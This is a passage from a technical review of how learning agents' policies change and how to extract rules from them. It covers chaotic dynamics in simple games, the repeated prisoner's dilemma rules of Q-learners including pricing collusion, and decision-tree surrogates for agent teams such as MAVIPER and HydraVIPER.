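A third action can make play unpredictable as well as unsettled. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studied two reinforcement learners playing rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, they found chaos, with simple or complex paths depending on the starting probabilities. On a chaotic path, a tiny difference at the start grows until the two resulting paths have little in common. Even for someone who knows exactly how both players learn, forecasting their rules far ahead requires extremely precise measurements of their current rules. When the game was not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues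 found only temporary chaotic behaviour.

Play may not settle even when the players have memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations* finds both repeating loops and chaos among learners that gradually forget old payoffs. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) reports that play diverges from Nash equilibrium among players who can respond to earlier rounds.

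### Games in which play converges

Play does settle if each player has one action that is always better than the others. If heads always earned at least 0.5 more than tails, multiplicative weights with η = 0.5 would multiply the odds of heads by at least exp(0.25) each round. After 20 rounds, the odds would be at least 148 times their starting value, and a rule such as "play heads" would stay valid.

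Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in zero-sum games with the continuous methods above, play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always chooses one action. In other zero-sum games, players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. Negative rules can therefore outlast positive ones. In such a game, "never play scissors" might stay true for good, while "prefer rock" keeps reversing.

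In potential games, a single quantity rises whenever any one player improves its own payoff, so players who take turns improving must eventually stop. The market selection game has this property, which explains why its players reached stable arrangements when they moved one at a time. But they oscillated when they all moved at once, so convergence depends on how players learn as well as on the game. The same is true of zero-sum games, where certain modified methods, such as "optimistic" multiplicative weights, do converge.

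### Four rules that lose nothing

Matching pennies has no state to observe, so there is little for rules to describe. The repeated prisoner's dilemma allows richer policies that are still short enough to write out in full. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If each player remembers only the previous round, there are four possible states, and a policy is exactly four if-then rules.

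| IF in the last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |
| only this player defected | defect | defect | defect |
| only the other player defected | defect | defect | defect |
| both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

A Q-learning agent for this game stores eight Q-values, two for each state, so anyone can read its rules directly from them. This requires no fitting or simplification, and a second extraction gives the same rules. The agent departs from these rules only when it explores. If it picks an action at random 10% of the time, it still picks the rule's action in half of those cases, so the rules match its actions 95% of the time.

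Changing even one rule can greatly affect how often agents cooperate. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in what they do after both players have defected. Suppose both players use the same rule set and explore 10% of the time. With win-stay, lose-shift, they return to cooperation soon after an accidental defection, and both cooperate in about 82% of rounds. With grim trigger, they return only if both happen to explore cooperation in the same round, and both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds.

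### Which rules persist

With one round of memory, there are 16 possible rule sets. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) credits Usui and Ueda (2021) and Meylahn and Janssen (2022) with showing that only the three in the table can form an equilibrium. Whether they do depends on the payoffs and the discount factor δ, which is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

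The conditions are easy to work out if exploration is ignored. Always defecting is an equilibrium for every δ, since cooperating against a constant defector earns 0 instead of 1. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round, when both players defect, so defecting lowers the discounted return if δ is greater than one half. Against grim trigger, a defection loses 2 points in every later round, so δ needs to exceed only one third. At δ = 0.4, an agent playing against win-stay, lose-shift would learn to defect, while two agents with grim trigger would have no reason to change.

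Meylahn and Janssen also related these equilibria to Q-learning in batches, in which players keep their policies fixed for many rounds before each update. According to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), infinitely long batches make each player switch to its best response to the other, so rules that are best responses to each other persist. Finite batches make the estimates noisy. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a finding by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) that this noise can help players cooperate. Noise can therefore move players out of mutual defection, so an equilibrium is not always permanent.

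Rules can also change in a predictable order. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses an agent that plays against itself and starts with Q-values that are much too high. If it learns slowly enough, it first always defects, then moves to "lose-shift", which cooperates only after both sides have defected, and ends with win-stay, lose-shift. Each step changes one of the four rules. Extracting the rules at three different times could therefore give three different lists, each exact when extracted, but only the last would stay valid.

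Many studies of pricing algorithms reduce exploration until learning effectively stops, which fixes whatever rules the agents have at that point. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that real pricing algorithms will probably keep exploring so that they can adapt to new conditions. They therefore hold both exploration and the learning rate constant, so no pair of rule sets lasts forever. They prove that, for a small enough learning rate, play can get from any pair of rule sets to any pair made up of best responses. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the share of time spent in each pair converges in the long run.

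As with policy churn, how long a rule set lasts depends largely on the gap between the Q-values of the two actions. With the payoffs above, δ = 0.9 and no exploration, always defecting has a gap of 1 in every state. The smallest gap for win-stay, lose-shift is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so its rules should change more easily. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3, the smallest gap for win-stay, lose-shift would be 1.75, and always defecting would be the less stable policy. Meylahn and Schäfer turned a comparison of this kind into a formula that predicts whether cooperation will dominate. In simulations, the formula's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.95.

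The formula predicts shares of time, so a reader can't use it to predict which rules the agents will have next week. Agents can also seem settled for a long time before their rules change. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes temporary cooperation, and rules extracted during such a phase could pass many tests before they fail.

### Decision trees for a team

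Extracting a surrogate for each neural-network agent in a team raises a new difficulty. The simplest method, IVIPER, applies VIPER to one agent at a time while the others keep their original networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with skilled partners, but may later have to work with other short trees that make mistakes.

*MAVIPER* introduces both IVIPER and a method that grows the trees together:

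1. Let the current trees control all the agents, and record what each teacher would have done.
2. For each agent, favour states where its worst action would cost the most, averaged over what the other agents might do.
3. Grow each tree by one level in turn. Before each split, predict what the team's finished trees would do in each recorded state, and discard states where too few of them would match their teachers.
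4. Stop at a set depth, repeat the process with new states, and keep the best set of trees.

In the experiments, a team of three kept a state only if at least two of its predicted trees were right. This filter focuses a short tree's few splits on states where the rest of the team will also act correctly.

The main results come from small simulated worlds. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. With trees four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes, averaged over five kinds of adversary, compared with 33% for IVIPER's and 89% for the original networks. Each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one.

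This division of labour is easy to understand, but it may not describe the teacher networks. *MAVIPER* measures how well the trees perform rather than how often they match their teachers. Growing the trees jointly could also create a clearer division than the teachers had, because the filter removes states where the other trees fail.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani et al., 2025) introduced a faster method, HydraVIPER. It trains each tree separately but draws the training states for the whole team from one shared sample. A state's weight is the team's average Q-value for the teachers' joint action minus their average Q-value for the worst joint action. Suppose that in some state two traffic lights lose 1 point if one makes a mistake and 8 if both do. IVIPER gives this state a weight of 1 for each light, because it evaluates each light's actions with the other acting correctly,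 while HydraVIPER gives it a weight of 8.

HydraVIPER also saves simulation time. It collects new episodes only to replace states where the team's choice hardly matters, which leaves more episodes for later rounds, when the trees are better. To choose the final trees, it uses most of its test episodes on the most promising candidates. For large teams, it can divide the agents into groups of neighbours. Splitting seven traffic lights into two groups cut the largest number of joint actions to consider from 1,944 to 72.

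| Task (trees four levels deep) | Teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HydraVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents covering three targets, penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Two defenders and an adversary, reward | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Three traffic lights in Cologne, queue | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt, queue | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

Lower numbers are better in every row except the second. HydraVIPER performed about as well as MAVIPER in the first two tasks and better in the traffic tasks. In the first task, it took 206 seconds, compared with almost six hours for MAVIPER. In Ingolstadt, its trees produced shorter queues than their teacher networks, so the trees must sometimes have acted differently. This suits Chen and colleagues' aim of replacing the networks with the trees.

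Neither study tests the trees after the teachers have learned further. HydraVIPER's way of saving episodes depends on the teachers staying the same. Chen and colleagues prove that a state with zero weight keeps that weight in later rounds, because the teachers and their Q-values don't change. If the teachers were still learning, a state that made no difference before could become important.

The closest test, in *MAVIPER*, freezes the trees and trains a new neural opponent against them. The opponent's gain over its previous result measures how exploitable the trees are. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three depths tested. This is useful to know before deploying the trees, but it doesn't show whether they would still match their teachers if the teachers had also adapted to the new opponent.

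A direct test would continue training all the teachers together and measure each tree's fidelity at intervals. It should also measure how often all the trees match their teachers at once, because small losses in each tree's fidelity can produce a larger loss for the team. If three trees each match their teachers in 95% of states and their errors are independent, all three match in 86% of states. If further learning lowers each tree's fidelity to 87%, the joint figure falls to 66%.

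### Current policy, average behaviour or learning rule

An explanation of a learning agent can describe its current policy, its average behaviour over a period, or the learning rule that changes its policy. The table gives all three descriptions for the matcher in round 9.

| What to explain | Description of the matcher | What keeps it valid | What it fails to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Plays heads 7% of the time | Play has converged or learning has stopped | What the matcher does after further updates |
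| Average behaviour | Plays heads about half the time | The period covers complete cycles | What the matcher does in a given round |
| Learning rule | Raises the odds of heads when the opponent favours heads | Nobody changes the learning method or its settings | Any action, unless the current policies are also known |

Of the three, only the current policy directly shows an operator what the agent will do now, and most of the surrogates discussed so far describe that policy. If the agents' policies keep cycling as they learn, each surrogate needs a date and a new test after every update.

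An accurate average can hide large changes from round to round. The matcher has a 22% chance of winning in round 11 and an 85% chance in round 17, although both players' averages suggest a nearly even game. The average also depends on the period chosen. The first cycle takes about 19 rounds and the second about 31, so a 20-round average that covers the first cycle covers only part of the second. Over rounds 26 to 45, for example, the matcher plays heads 26% of the time. In games that are not zero-sum, low regret doesn't guarantee sensible averages. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that players can have low regret while playing only actions that are always worse than some alternative.

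For a regulator, however, an average may be the most useful description. Suppose two pricing agents spend 70% of their time with rules that keep prices high and 30% with rules that compete. An inspector who extracts the rules once has a 30% chance of seeing only competition. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the harm to consumers depends on how high prices are and how long they stay high, and a single set of rules can't show the duration.

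The learning rule stays valid longest, and together with both players' probabilities in round 9, it gives their exact probabilities in round 10. Longer forecasts are possible in matching pennies but quickly become unreliable in a chaotic game. For an agent with a large neural network, the learning rule is often public but explains little about behaviour. Computing the next policy would also require all the network's weights, the latest batch of experience and similar information about every other learner.

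Some rules can also outlast the policy they belong to. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three possible equilibria include the rule "IF exactly one player defected THEN defect" and differ only after rounds in which both players did the same thing. An operator could extract the rules at regular intervals and print beside each one the share of extractions in which it appeared. Readers would then know which rules are likely to hold when they next consult the list.
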